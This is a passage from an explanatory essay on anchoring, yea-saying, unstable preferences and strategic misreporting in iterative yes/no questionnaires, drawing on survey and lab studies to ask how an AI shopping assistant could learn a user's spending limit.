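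Van Soest and Hurd checked the first answers separately by comparing them with a group who could first name an amount themselves and got yes/no questions only if they couldn't or wouldn't. Based on that group, 21% should have said yes to a first question at $2,000, but 30% did. At $500, about 82% should have said yes and 83% did. Most people spent more than $500, so anchoring should have pulled some of their estimates below that value and produced extra noes. The pattern of extra yeses at $2,000 and almost no change at $500 fits yea-saying better. Once van Soest and Hurd allowed for yea-saying, they found no evidence of anchoring in the first answers. They did not test the later answers, where they regard anchoring as well established.

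A similar lopsided pattern had already turned up in experiments by Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*. They asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum two questions about willingness to pay and three factual ones, such as the height of California's tallest redwood. One group simply named figures. Five other groups first said whether their figure was above or below a given value, and then named it. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade give the averages over all five questions:

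| Value asked about | Expected from the free answers | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 4.3% above it | 21.6% above it |
| Lowest | 21.5% below it | 15.8% below it |

People placed themselves above the value too often at both the low and high ends. Kahneman and his co-authors read this as anchoring that is stronger for high numbers, but yea-saying could produce the same pattern. An earlier experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman counts against yea-saying as the full explanation. They asked whether quantities were "more or less" than a given number, a question that can't be answered with yes, and 27% of answers still put the quantity above a value that only 15% should have.

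Whatever the cause, the first answer is less reliable than the formula assumes. This is a problem for plain bisection, because it can't recover from a false yes at 70.

Changing the wording is a more direct test for yea-saying. Bhattacharya and Isen randomly gave some of their students yes/no questions and others a neutral version that asked what they would have done. The first fee was accepted by 38% of students with the yes/no wording and 27% with the neutral wording. Final willingness to pay was about 30% higher with the yes/no wording, an error at least as large as the one anchoring caused in the same survey.

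### How strong is the pull?

Boyle and colleagues asked 188 boaters and canoeists what they would pay to keep the scenery along the Wisconsin River, starting from an amount drawn at random between $10 and $120. Each extra dollar in the first question raised the final figure by about 32 cents. If the formula is right, this slope is an estimate of γ. They also reanalysed a survey of divers off the Louisiana coast and found a slope of about 40 cents, though from only five group averages.

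They then asked hunters what they would pay for a permit for a one-day deer hunt, with starting values between $0 and $500. For 69 hunters the sale was imaginary, and each extra dollar in the starting value added 15 cents to the final figure. Another 68 could really buy the permit, and for them each extra dollar lowered the final figure by 3 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. The fitted lines predict that a hunter who started at $500 would end at about $85 in the imaginary sale and $17 in the real one.

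Boyle and colleagues suggest that people take more care when a mistake costs them money. The result for the real sale is fairly precise, since its margin of error excludes a slope as large as the 15 cents in the imaginary sale, but it comes from a single experiment with a few dozen hunters. A spending limit for an AI assistant falls between the real and imaginary sales, because the money is real but the user doesn't pay when answering and can usually change the limit later.

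Visits to the health centre were free in the Stanford survey, and Bhattacharya and Isen asked students whether they would still have made their last visit if it had cost a certain amount. The first amount was picked at random from four values. Average willingness to pay rose with that first amount, from $13.20 when it was $5 to $15.27 at $20, $17.96 at $35 and $20.79 at $50. These students had the neutral wording, so yea-saying is an unlikely explanation.

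In the museum experiment, visitors who first considered paying $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year named $20.30 on average, and those who first considered $400 named $143.12. In Spain, the share of spending people would give up for perfect health also rose with the starting value. Compared with people who started at a 25% cut, those who started at 12.5% would give up 6.6 percentage points less, and those who started at 50% would give up 9.9 points more.

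Sun and colleagues' experiment is the closest in form to the methods that AI systems use, because it measured how much people value different levels of something. Participants imagined renting a flat for between 700 and 1,500 euros a month and had to find the rent that splits this range into two drops of equal value. The high group first said whether they would accept more extra commuting for a drop from 1,500 to 1,340 euros or from 1,340 to 700, then answered the same question with 1,180 in place of 1,340. The low group answered it with 860 and 1,020. Everyone then named their own midpoint.

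On a scale where 0 is the lowest rent and 1 the highest, the midpoint averaged 0.42 in the low group and 0.49 in the high group, a difference of about 56 euros. For commuting distance, the averages were 0.40 and 0.45. The distance difference was significant in a comparison of just these two groups, but narrowly missed significance in a test across all five groups. Most of the shift came from the high numbers, since a group that saw no numbers averaged 0.43 for rent and 0.41 for distance, close to the low group.

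The next table puts the results on one scale. For the seabird results and Sun and colleagues' experiment, the weight is the gap between the average answers divided by the gap between the first values people saw.

| Study | Subject | Weight of the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Herriges and Shogren | Water quality | 0.36 |
| Boyle and colleagues | River scenery | 0.32 |
| Boyle and colleagues | Diving | 0.41 |
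| Boyle and colleagues | Deer hunt, imaginary sale | 0.15 |
| Boyle and colleagues | Deer hunt, real sale | −0.03 |
| Green and colleagues | Seabirds | 0.31 |
| Bhattacharya and Isen | Health centre fees | 0.20 (logarithmic formula) |
| Burone and Leitner | Perfect health | 0.30 to 0.42 |
| Sun and colleagues | Rent | 0.12 |
| Sun and colleagues | Commuting distance | 0.08 |

A weight of 0.3, as in the running example, is typical of the surveys about hypothetical payments. But these weights are averages over many people, and they don't show how far any one person's answer moves. Suppose the questionnaire starts at 70 dollars for a large group of users whose limit is 40. If everyone's answer moves 30% of the way from 40 to 70, they all end at 49. If three in ten adopt 70 as their limit and the others ignore it, the average is also 49. An assistant with a single user would be 9 dollars off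 in the first case. In the second, it would have a 70% chance of being exactly right and a 30% chance of being 30 dollars off.

The effect may have more than one cause. In the Spanish survey, many people's final answers exactly matched a number they had seen, with clusters at 12.5% in the low group and 50% in the high group. Nearly a third of respondents also gave a final figure that contradicted their own earlier choices, which shouldn't happen if people simply carry a shifted threshold from one question to the next.

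### Experiments that found little or nothing

Boyle and colleagues list three early studies that found no sign of starting-point bias, but note that these used only two or three starting values, or values close together. In 1981, for instance, Thayer compared starting values of $1 and $10. Even with a weight of 0.3 on the starting value, the two averages would differ by only $2.70, which is easy to miss when people's answers vary widely. Thayer's average was slightly lower with the $10 start.

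Brookshire and others compared starting values of $1, $10 and $50 in a 1981 study of air quality. Samples reports that 30 of their 36 comparisons showed no significant difference at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results out of 36, so the six they found are weak evidence for or against bias. Results on health care are also mixed. Burone and Leitner cite a study of insecticide-treated bed nets that found no bias and a study of pneumonia vaccines that found a large bias.

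Some positive results are weaker than they look. The rules of Samples' game account for part of the tenfold gap between the fishermen who started at $1 and those who started at $800. A fisherman who would pay at most 50 cents said no at $1, and the interviewer recorded $1. If he had started at $800, the lowest figure the interviewer could have recorded was $25, unless he insisted on paying nothing. Ten of the 25 people who started at $800 also refused to play, compared with two of the 25 who started at $1, and those who stayed may have been keener.

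Samples also found that 76 of 200 games ended at the starting value, and took this as a possible sign of very strong anchoring. But his rules ended the game immediately if a player said no at $1 or yes at $800, so many of these players may just have answered one question truthfully.

### Questionnaires about AI

No published experiment seems to have randomised the starting value in a questionnaire about AI behaviour, although a small or recent one could easily have been missed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) does, however, warn that when an AI agent learns a user's attitude to risk from a list of choices between safer and riskier bets, the order and range of the list could anchor the user.

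*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a test of anchoring, though it varied the wording of a question instead of a starting number. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's comparisons. Participants compared two paths through a task, and the groups differed only in the question they answered about them. The researchers considered several wordings to steer people towards judging by immediate results, including "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" An experiment on anchoring could use the same design and give each group a different first number.

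It is hard to guess whether the weight would be larger or smaller than in the surveys. The deer hunt suggests that real consequences reduce anchoring. But users are often unsure what limit they want, and they may assume that an assistant has a reason for the number it names. If it opens with "May I spend 70 dollars without asking?", they could take 70 dollars as a recommendation.

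## Whether a shifted answer is an error or a preference

In the shopping example, a user with a limit of 40 dollars hears a first question about 70 dollars and then answers as if the limit were 49. It seems natural to call the extra 9 dollars an error and subtract it. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The user has a threshold before the questions begin.
2. The starting value is irrelevant to that threshold.
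3. So any effect of the starting value is an error, and the assistant should correct it.

The argument is valid, but there are reasons to doubt both premises. People often seem to have only a rough idea of their threshold until someone asks. And nobody can tell from a person's answers alone whether a number should have influenced them.

### Is there a threshold before the questions?

The best-known evidence that people may not have a settled preference before they are asked comes from experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In one experiment, 55 business students at MIT looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, they said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. The sales were real, but each student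 could buy at most one product. Students with digits in the top fifth would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

If the digits were evenly spread, these figures give an anchoring weight of about 0.5 for the keyboard and 0.14 for the chocolates, which had the smallest gap. In the deer hunt experiment, anchoring disappeared once hunters could buy a permit, but real money didn't remove it here.

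The students were much more consistent about which products they preferred. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the first valuation is partly arbitrary and later ones are consistent with it.

They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single threshold. Suppose a student would accept anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for the better one. At $60 she would refuse both, but at $25 she could say yes or no to either. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine at $25, that answer becomes a precedent, and she now has to value the better wine at more than $25.

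Anchors also shifted prices for something people had just experienced, which suggests that the students' limited knowledge of the products doesn't fully explain their answers. In another experiment, 132 people at MIT heard a 30-second high-pitched noise. The researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap didn't close over nine rounds with real payments. Both groups also asked for more when the noise was longer, and in similar proportions, so someone who saw only one group's answers would have concluded that these people knew exactly what the noise was worth to them.

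The order of the questions also mattered. Ninety students said how much they would want to be paid to listen to noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some starting with the shortest and others with the longest. For the 300-second noise, the first group asked for $5.56 and the second for $3.65. Each group had already set a price for another length and had to stay consistent with it. Each answer in a bisection constrains later answers in the same way, since a user who has said yes at 37.50 can hardly say no at 30.

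The same students ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the starting value had no detectable effect on the ranking. So their underlying preferences may be more stable than their answers, and the arbitrary part may be the translation into a number. That number doesn't have to be an amount of money. In an experiment at Berkeley, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. Those first asked about one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those first asked about three minutes would put up with an average of 162 seconds.

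These experiments were small and mostly used students at one university. The large gap for the keyboard calls for some caution because it came from a class of 55. The experiments also used prices and noises that people rarely have to think about. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers hold a middle view, in which people construct their preferences when they are new to a subject, as someone is when first setting a spending limit for an AI assistant. That is one reason to give people practice rounds before the questions that count.

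### How stable are people's answers?

If people have exact thresholds, they should give the same answer when they get the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which of two patients should get a donated kidney, a decision that researchers have considered handing to AI. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered up to 60 questions a day on ten days. Six of the questions came up repeatedly, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

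People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three clear cases, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. Tossing a coin every time would give a rate of about 40%, so the answers were far from random, but only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial cases people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6.

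The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients. The closer two patients' scores were under those weights, the less stable the person's choice between them was. This is a problem for bisection, which asks most of its questions near the threshold, where the two options are close.

A person whose answers are unstable may still have a preference. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, someone who is indifferent between two patients could pick different ones on different days without changing their mind. Such a person has a range within which either answer is acceptable, so reporting one exact value overstates how precise their preference is.

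Yes/no questions hide this band because they don't let people say they are undecided. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to flip a coin.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
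| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time. Splitting those flips evenly gives the more popular patient 77% of the votes, compared with 83% when people had to choose, which suggests that people didn't flip only when the patients seemed equally deserving. Ignoring the flips gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have been votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice. Many undecided people were therefore leaning one way, and a forced answer records that lean as if it were a firm preference.

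McElfresh and colleagues list reasons other than a tie for not choosing between two options. Both may be too bad to accept or too good to give up, or each may be better in some respects. So if the shopping assistant's user answers "not sure" at 45 dollars, 45 may be close to the user's limit, or the user may not want to set a limit without knowing what the purchase is.

### Would people notice the wrong answer?

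An assistant could show the user the limit it has found and ask whether it is right, but one experiment suggests that this may not catch many mistakes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses, the same task that companies use to train language models. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained some of the choices on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

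People failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. They had earlier found it when people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

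The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice a swap. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they hadn't chosen this response, and paid participants may not bother to complain. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some participants' explanations also matched the response they had originally picked, so they remembered something of their choice. A spending limit of 40 dollars may also be easier to remember than a paragraph of text.

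Wu takes the result as evidence that people construct preferences while answering, but the experiment doesn't establish that. People might have had good reasons for their original choice and then trusted the page more than their memory. Either way, a user's agreement with "Your limit is 49 dollars" is weak evidence that the limit was 49 dollars before they saw the statement.

Together, the experiments support only a weaker version of the first premise. People do have preferences before the questions begin, as the clear kidney cases and the stable rankings of products show. But on a subject they haven't thought about, these preferences may only narrow the threshold to a range. If the user would have been comfortable with any limit from 31 to 49, they had no exact threshold of 40 for a correction to recover.

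### Is the starting value irrelevant?

Suppose that the user did have a limit of exactly 40. It still has to be shown that the move to 49 was a mistake and not a change of preference. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, explains the difficulty in *Three anchorings* with three ways of selling chocolate. In each of them, one detail changes and people offer a different price:

- They think about the last two digits of their social security number before naming a price.
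- They buy from a rude seller instead of a polite one.
- They get disgusting chocolate instead of delicious chocolate.

Almost everyone would call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of the taste a preference. The effect of the rude seller is debatable, because the chocolate is the same but people may reasonably care whom they buy from. Yet the behaviour has the same form in all three cases.

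The shopping assistant has the same problem. The user's limit may be 40 dollars, with the starting value adding an error of 9, or the user may like limits close to numbers they have recently heard and so really prefer 49. Both descriptions predict the same answers to every question from every starting value. Randomising the starting value shows how much it affects the answers, but not whether it should affect them. The second description sounds absurd because of what people already believe about human beings, not because of anything in the data.

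Armstrong concludes that an AI system needs an additional, normative assumption about which influences ought to count as part of a preference. He proposes taking this assumption from the way people judge one another. People often agree on when they or others are being irrational, and he takes this as a sign that they have similar models of how a person works. An AI system that learned those models could separate the influence of the digits from the person's taste, as people do.

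This settles the easy cases, since nobody would defend a spending limit by saying it resembles their social security number. But Armstrong predicts people's verdicts without having run an experiment, and he accepts that the agreement isn't perfect. This agreement is weakest in cases like the rude seller, where the system would need it most.

The number an assistant names is often one of those cases. If the assistant starts at 70 because most people with similar shopping habits choose a limit of about 70, a user who hears this and moves to 49 may have learned something useful. If the assistant drew 70 at random, the same move looks like a bias. So whether the starting value is relevant depends on where it came from and what the user believes about it, and the yes/no answers don't include either piece of information.

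However, people don't seem to treat the numbers purely as information. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises of similar unpleasantness and asked about a different payment before each. One group heard 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other heard the same amounts in reverse order. By the last noise, both groups had heard all three numbers, so if they had treated them only as information about a fair payment, they should have asked for about the same amount. If anything, the latest number should have counted most, because it came with the noise they were pricing. But the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The first number still had more influence than the latest, which is hard to defend as careful reasoning.

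### Changing one's mind for good reasons

People can also change their answers during a questionnaire without any anchor. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each session to see whether people changed the weight they gave each fact about the patients.

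Some people gave fairly stable answers but based them on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Other people gave unstable answers and kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. They might not have formed a view yet, or they might have been answering carelessly.

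The choice of target matters in practice. Models trained on each person's own answers made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. In most tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after the training session.

Keswani and colleagues say that an AI system should follow legitimate changes and ignore arbitrary ones, but that records of choices don't show which is which. This is the same problem Armstrong described, now with real data. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, which should help when a user can say "I raised my limit because I'd forgotten about delivery costs". It will probably help less with anchoring, because people may not know that a number has influenced them, and Wu's participants readily explained choices they hadn't made.

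### When adaptive questions work

*Moral Change or Noise?* mostly used random questions. Stable preferences matter more when each question is chosen based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, names three conditions that such adaptive methods rely on: preferences must be stable and not depend on the order of the questions, the system must assume roughly the right form for those preferences, and the answers must not be too noisy.

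The researchers tested what happens when these conditions fail, using simulated participants who answered up to 50 questions. Most participants scored each option by a weighted sum of its features. In one set of tests, their weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Before the change, both adaptive methods predicted answers better than choosing questions at random did.

After the change, how well the adaptive methods did depended on how complicated the preferences were. With five features, the better adaptive method, which was Bayesian, usually recovered. When participants switched early to using only their most important feature, this method was outperforming random questions again within ten questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

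In plain bisection, old answers can keep the assistant from finding a limit that has changed. Suppose the user truthfully says no at 50, then remembers delivery costs and raises the limit to 60. The assistant never asks about anything above 50 again, so it is as stuck as it would be after a false answer. Questions at random values would eventually have included one at 55, and the user's yes would have contradicted the earlier no.

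Some simulated participants followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to any patient over a certain age, while the system assumed they used a weighted sum of features. With few features, the adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse. With many, the Bayesian method was slightly ahead after 30 questions. Adaptive questions also lost much of their advantage when participants relied on facts unknown to the system. These results come from simulations, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does with people.

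In these tests, a method recovers when it learns the new preference, so the later preference counts as the right one. That makes sense when a person has reconsidered. When anchoring caused the shift, the earlier preference is usually considered the right one. Whether an adaptive method that quickly finds 49 has succeeded therefore depends on whether the user now prefers 49 or still wants 40.

### Correcting the answer or reporting a range

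Even if part of the shift is an error, correcting it may do harm. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether the "true" values behind people's answers correspond to anything real, whether a correction could remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open, but the shopping example suggests that the worries are justified.

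If a user moved from 40 to 49 dollars because 70 was a sensible recommendation, the assistant discards that information by moving the limit back to 40. A correction based on an average anchoring weight also changes the limits of people who weren't anchored. Someone whose questionnaire starts at 10 dollars, but who ignores that figure and truthfully ends at 31, would get a corrected limit of 40.

The correction can be abused because the weight is uncertain. If a user starts at 10 dollars and ends at 31, the corrected limit is about 33 dollars with a weight of 0.1 and 62.50 with a weight of 0.6. Herriges and Shogren's estimate for water quality is compatible with either weight. A shop that wanted its customers' assistants to spend more could start everyone at 10 dollars, choose the higher weight, and say that it was only removing a bias.

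These objections don't show that the assistant should leave the answers alone. Leaving 49 uncorrected is also a decision, and it lets whoever picks the starting value control part of the result. The same shop could, for example, start everyone at 100.

Reporting a range is more honest. Conitzer and colleagues mention letting people give imprecise ratings, such as "between 7 and 9", and a range also fits the idea that people have several acceptable values. If starting at 10 dollars leads to an answer of 31 and starting at 70 leads to 49, the assistant could report a limit of 31 to 49 dollars. It could then buy a 25-dollar ink cartridge without asking and always ask about a 60-dollar one. For a 45-dollar purchase, it would have to consider whether asking unnecessarily is worse than buying without permission, and asking unnecessarily is usually the less serious mistake.

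The range still depends on the starting values. Under the same formula, starting at 1 and at 100 would give a range of about 28 to 58. The range is also hard to measure for a single user, who will remember their answers from the first run, from 10 upwards, when the assistant starts again from 70. Letting the user say "not sure" avoids the second run, but that answer can mean several things.

A system that many people share eventually needs one policy. If the heart transplant researchers randomised which comparison people saw first, they could train a separate policy on each group's weights. If the policies gave nearly all the hearts to the same patients, it would hardly matter whether the shift between the groups was an error or a preference. Otherwise, someone would have to choose between the policies, and more yes/no questions wouldn't settle which was right.

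## Untruthful answers that steer the later questions

Anchoring can distort the answers of someone who is trying to be truthful. Other people misreport on purpose, and an iterative questionnaire can give them a reason to, because each answer affects what the next question offers. This incentive is clearest in economic experiments, where participants receive what they choose, though usually for only one question, drawn at random at the end.

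Suppose an economist wants to know what a lottery ticket is worth to a participant, between 0 and 100 dollars, and the participant values it at 40. The economist asks three questions, each offering a choice between the ticket and a sure amount set by bisection, and then pays out one of the participant's three choices at random.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average worth | Economist's conclusion |
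|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Takes 50 | Refuses 25, keeps ticket (40) | Refuses 37.50, keeps ticket (40) | 43.3 | 37.50 to 50 |
| One lie | Refuses 50, keeps ticket (40) | Takes 75 | Takes 62.50 | 59.2 | 50 to 62.50 |

Her only lie is refusing 50. Her other two answers are truthful, because she does prefer 75 and 62.50 to the ticket, and neither contradicts the first. The shopping assistant got stuck above 50 in the same way after a careless yes, but her wrong answer is deliberate and raises the average value of her choices by more than a third. With seven questions, her best plan is to refuse 50, 75 and 87.50 and then take every later offer. Her choices are then worth 68.8 on average instead of 42.1, and the economist concludes that the ticket is worth about 88 to her.

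If the economist had fixed all the questions in advance, lying could only hurt the respondent, because a false answer would get her the worse option if the draw picked that question and would change nothing otherwise. Healy (2026) traces this argument to one assumption, monotonicity, in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Monotonicity means that people prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good whatever the draw and better for some draws. The argument fails when an answer also changes the other questions.

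In Healy's example, which involves no prices, someone picks a favourite from *a*, *b* and *c*, then picks again from the remaining two, and the researcher gives them one of the two picks at random. A person who likes *a* best and *b* second has an equal chance of getting each if they answer honestly. Picking *b* first and *a* second gives the same chances, so honesty has no advantage. If the researcher is more likely to give them the second pick, they do better by lying.

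### When a second price looks like haggling

Surveys of willingness to pay usually don't pay anyone for their choices, but people may still expect their answers to affect what happens. Asking whether a household would pay £50 a year for cleaner rivers is a bit like holding a vote. If people believe that the programme really costs £50 and that the survey will influence the decision, saying yes makes them more likely to get cleaner rivers at that price. Anyone who values the programme at more than £50 should therefore say yes, and anyone who values it at less should say no, which makes a single question of this kind incentive compatible.

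A follow-up question makes the stated price harder to believe. Suppose someone who would pay up to £120 says yes to £50, and the interviewer then asks about £100. The programme can't cost both, so the price now seems negotiable, and refusing £100 looks like a way to keep it at £50. In *Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, Bateman, Day and colleagues credit earlier work, including a 2000 paper by Carson, Groves and Machina, with the point that a follow-up price isn't credible.

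If people haggle, fewer should say yes to a price when it follows a lower one. But DeShazo proposed a psychological explanation in 2002 that predicts the same pattern. Someone who has said yes to £50 may feel that the deal is done, and then see £100 as a loss. The answers alone can't show whether people are haggling or reacting to a perceived loss.

Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello tried to remove the surprise with a design they called "one-and-one-half-bound". The interviewer announces at the start that the cost lies between two amounts, say £50 and £100, and a random draw decides which to ask about first. If £50 comes first, the interviewer asks about £100 only after a yes. If £100 comes first, the interviewer asks about £50 only after a no.

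Bateman and colleagues tested this design on 1,254 households in and around Norwich in 2003. The interviewers asked about a higher water bill to pay for removing phosphates from sewage, which were harming nearby rivers and lakes. If the order of the prices made no difference, the share willing to pay £100 should have been about the same in every group. It ranged from 22.1% to 61.5%:

| How households met £100 | Other price announced | Would pay £100 |
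|---|---|---|
| Second, after a higher price | £200 | 61.5% |
| Second, after a higher price | £150 | 48.4% |
| First, as the lower price | £200 | 46.9% |
| First, as the lower price | £150 | 42.1% |
| First, as the higher price | £75 | 31.1% |
| First, as the higher price | £50 | 36.6% |
| First, as the higher price | £25 | 30.5% |
| Second, after a lower price | £75 | 32.7% |
| Second, after a lower price | £50 | 23.7% |
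| Second, after a lower price | £25 | 22.1% |

These shares include implied answers, so a household that refused £50 counts as refusing £100. Across all the prices, Bateman and colleagues made 48 comparisons between groups that faced the same price in different positions. The difference went in the direction the table suggests in 44 of them, and 23 of the differences were statistically significant.

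Most of the distortion came from second prices that were higher than the first. Average willingness to pay was £97 based on first answers alone. It fell to £87 when the researchers added second answers from households whose second price was higher, but only to £96 when they added those from households whose second price was lower.

Bateman and colleagues interpret the results as strategic behaviour. In the best-fitting model, people take the first price they hear to be the more likely cost, so their valuations move towards a point between the two prices but closer to the first. But someone who uses a price as a clue to the cost and then answers truthfully isn't misreporting. Ordinary anchoring could also explain why the first price gets more weight.

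Some of the pattern does look like haggling. Households that heard £100 first and knew a lower price was possible had a reason to refuse and wait for it. Between 30% and 37% of them accepted, compared with 42% to 47% of those for whom £100 was the lower price. (This evidence is not conclusive, because a statistical model of all the first answers found no clear difference between the two orders.)

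Haggling doesn't explain the top of the table well, though. When the prices were £100 and £200, nobody could hope for less than £100, yet more households accepted £100 when they were asked about £200 first. Some households that were asked about £100 first may have refused because they feared that a yes would invite the higher price, but anchoring on £200 is a simpler explanation. The survey shows that the order of the questions still affects answers when both prices are announced, but it doesn't show how many people lied.

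*Truth in Consequentiality* derives general conditions under which surveys with repeated yes/no choices are incentive compatible. The paper also reports a field experiment in which some decisions were financially binding and others had no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer such surveys truthfully, at least in some circumstances.

### Paying for where the search ends

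Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, look for payment rules that remove the incentive to lie. They begin with a simpler procedure than bisection. The economist offers a sure 10 dollars, then 20, then 30, and stops when the participant prefers the money to the ticket.

Basing payment on one randomly chosen question also works badly here. If the participant who values the ticket at 40 stops at 50, she has a one-in-five chance of receiving 50 and otherwise keeps the ticket, for an average payoff of 42. Holding out until 100 raises her average to 46, the highest possible. Holding out is also best for someone who values the ticket at 20 or 70, as long as every extra dollar matters equally to them. Everyone would therefore hold out until 100, and the economist would learn nothing about how much each person values the ticket.

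Echenique and Prasad's remedy is to make the payment depend only on where the search ends. The higher the final sure amount, the lower the participant's chance of receiving it. In this example, each step up could cut that chance to a third of what it was. Holding out for 60 dollars instead of 50 would double the participant's gain over the ticket from 10 dollars to 20, but she would be only a third as likely to get it, so she stops at 50. Participants still overstate their value by about one step, but the economist knows this and can correct for it. Since the route to the final answer no longer affects the payment, the economist can switch to bisection.

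The drawback is that very little money is at stake. If the chance is 100% for an offer of 10 dollars, it is 1 in 81 for an offer of 50, and the participant's best answer earns her 12 cents more on average than an honest one. Few participants would work out their best answer for so small a gain. The general condition in Echenique and Prasad's proof is much stricter and, with 100 steps, requires the chance to fall more than 200-fold at every step.

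For more general preferences, they propose a search whose result is the participant's reward. The economist lists all possible preferences, to whatever precision is needed, and matches each with the outcome that a person with that preference would like best. The participant compares the first outcome with the second, the winner with the third, and so on through the list, and receives the final winner. She is offered every outcome whatever she answers, so a lie can never bring a better offer and can only eliminate an outcome she prefers. The simplest version also assumes that people prefer outcomes meant for preferences closer to their own.

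This takes many questions. Finding a limit between 0 and 100 dollars to the nearest dollar takes about 100 comparisons, while bisection takes seven. With five unknown numbers and 20 possible values for each, the list has 3.2 million entries.

Echenique and Prasad found a much faster method for learning what someone believes about uncertain events. It uses the spherical scoring rule, which turns each possible belief into a bet whose payoffs are proportional to the probabilities, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Someone who thinks rain has an 80% chance does best by reporting that belief. Her bet would pay 0.97 if it rains and 0.24 if it doesn't, which she expects to be worth 0.82. If she claimed to be certain of rain, her bet would pay 1 or nothing, worth 0.80 to her, and if she claimed a 50% chance, it would pay 0.71 either way.

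With n possible events, the number of questions grows in proportion to at most

n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ)).

Here ε is the error allowed in the learned belief, and with high probability a participant can gain at most τ by lying. Both are inside logarithms, so making either ten times smaller adds relatively few questions. The formula gives only a rate of growth, so it doesn't show whether ten events would take 100 questions or 10,000.

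### Sealing the question in an envelope

A proof that participants do best by answering truthfully is of limited use if they don't understand it. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) tested three ways of assigning school places in a laboratory. One of them, Deferred Acceptance, is strategy-proof, meaning that families can't gain by answering falsely, while the other two can reward false answers. Parents often misreported under all three, and the rates of truthful answers did not differ significantly. The experiment didn't use an iterative questionnaire, but it suggests that people may answer untruthfully even when they have nothing to gain.

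In *Prince*, Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021) try to make the advantage of honesty obvious, telling participants, "If you write what you want, then you get what you want!" Before the first question, each participant receives a sealed envelope containing a full description of one choice. The researchers then ask for instructions, such as what to pick if the envelope offers a mug or 4 euros. At the end, they open the envelope and follow the instructions.

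Suppose the envelope in the lottery example holds one of seven sure amounts, from 12.50 to 87.50 dollars in steps of 12.50. If the participant falsely refuses 50, the next questions will still be about 75 and 62.50, but the envelope's contents will not change. Her false answer only means that the economist will give her the ticket if the envelope holds 50. That costs her 10 dollars one time in seven and gains her nothing.

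The envelope may also hold an amount the economist never asked about. Under Prince, she then chooses on the spot. This gives her no reason to lie, but her earlier answers may not matter much. If there are 127 possible amounts and the economist asks about seven, the chance that any of her answers will count is 5.5%. The economist could instead infer the missing choice, since someone who takes 50 would presumably also take 60. Healy recommends a version of this, in which the researcher pays participants as if they had answered an equivalent fixed list. More of the answers then affect the payment, but the researcher has to infer the missing choices correctly.

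Participants also have to believe that any question they see could be the one in the envelope. In Johnson and colleagues' adaptive experiment, some answers could lead to questions about very large sums, so the researchers told participants that one possible outcome was worth more than 3,000 euros.

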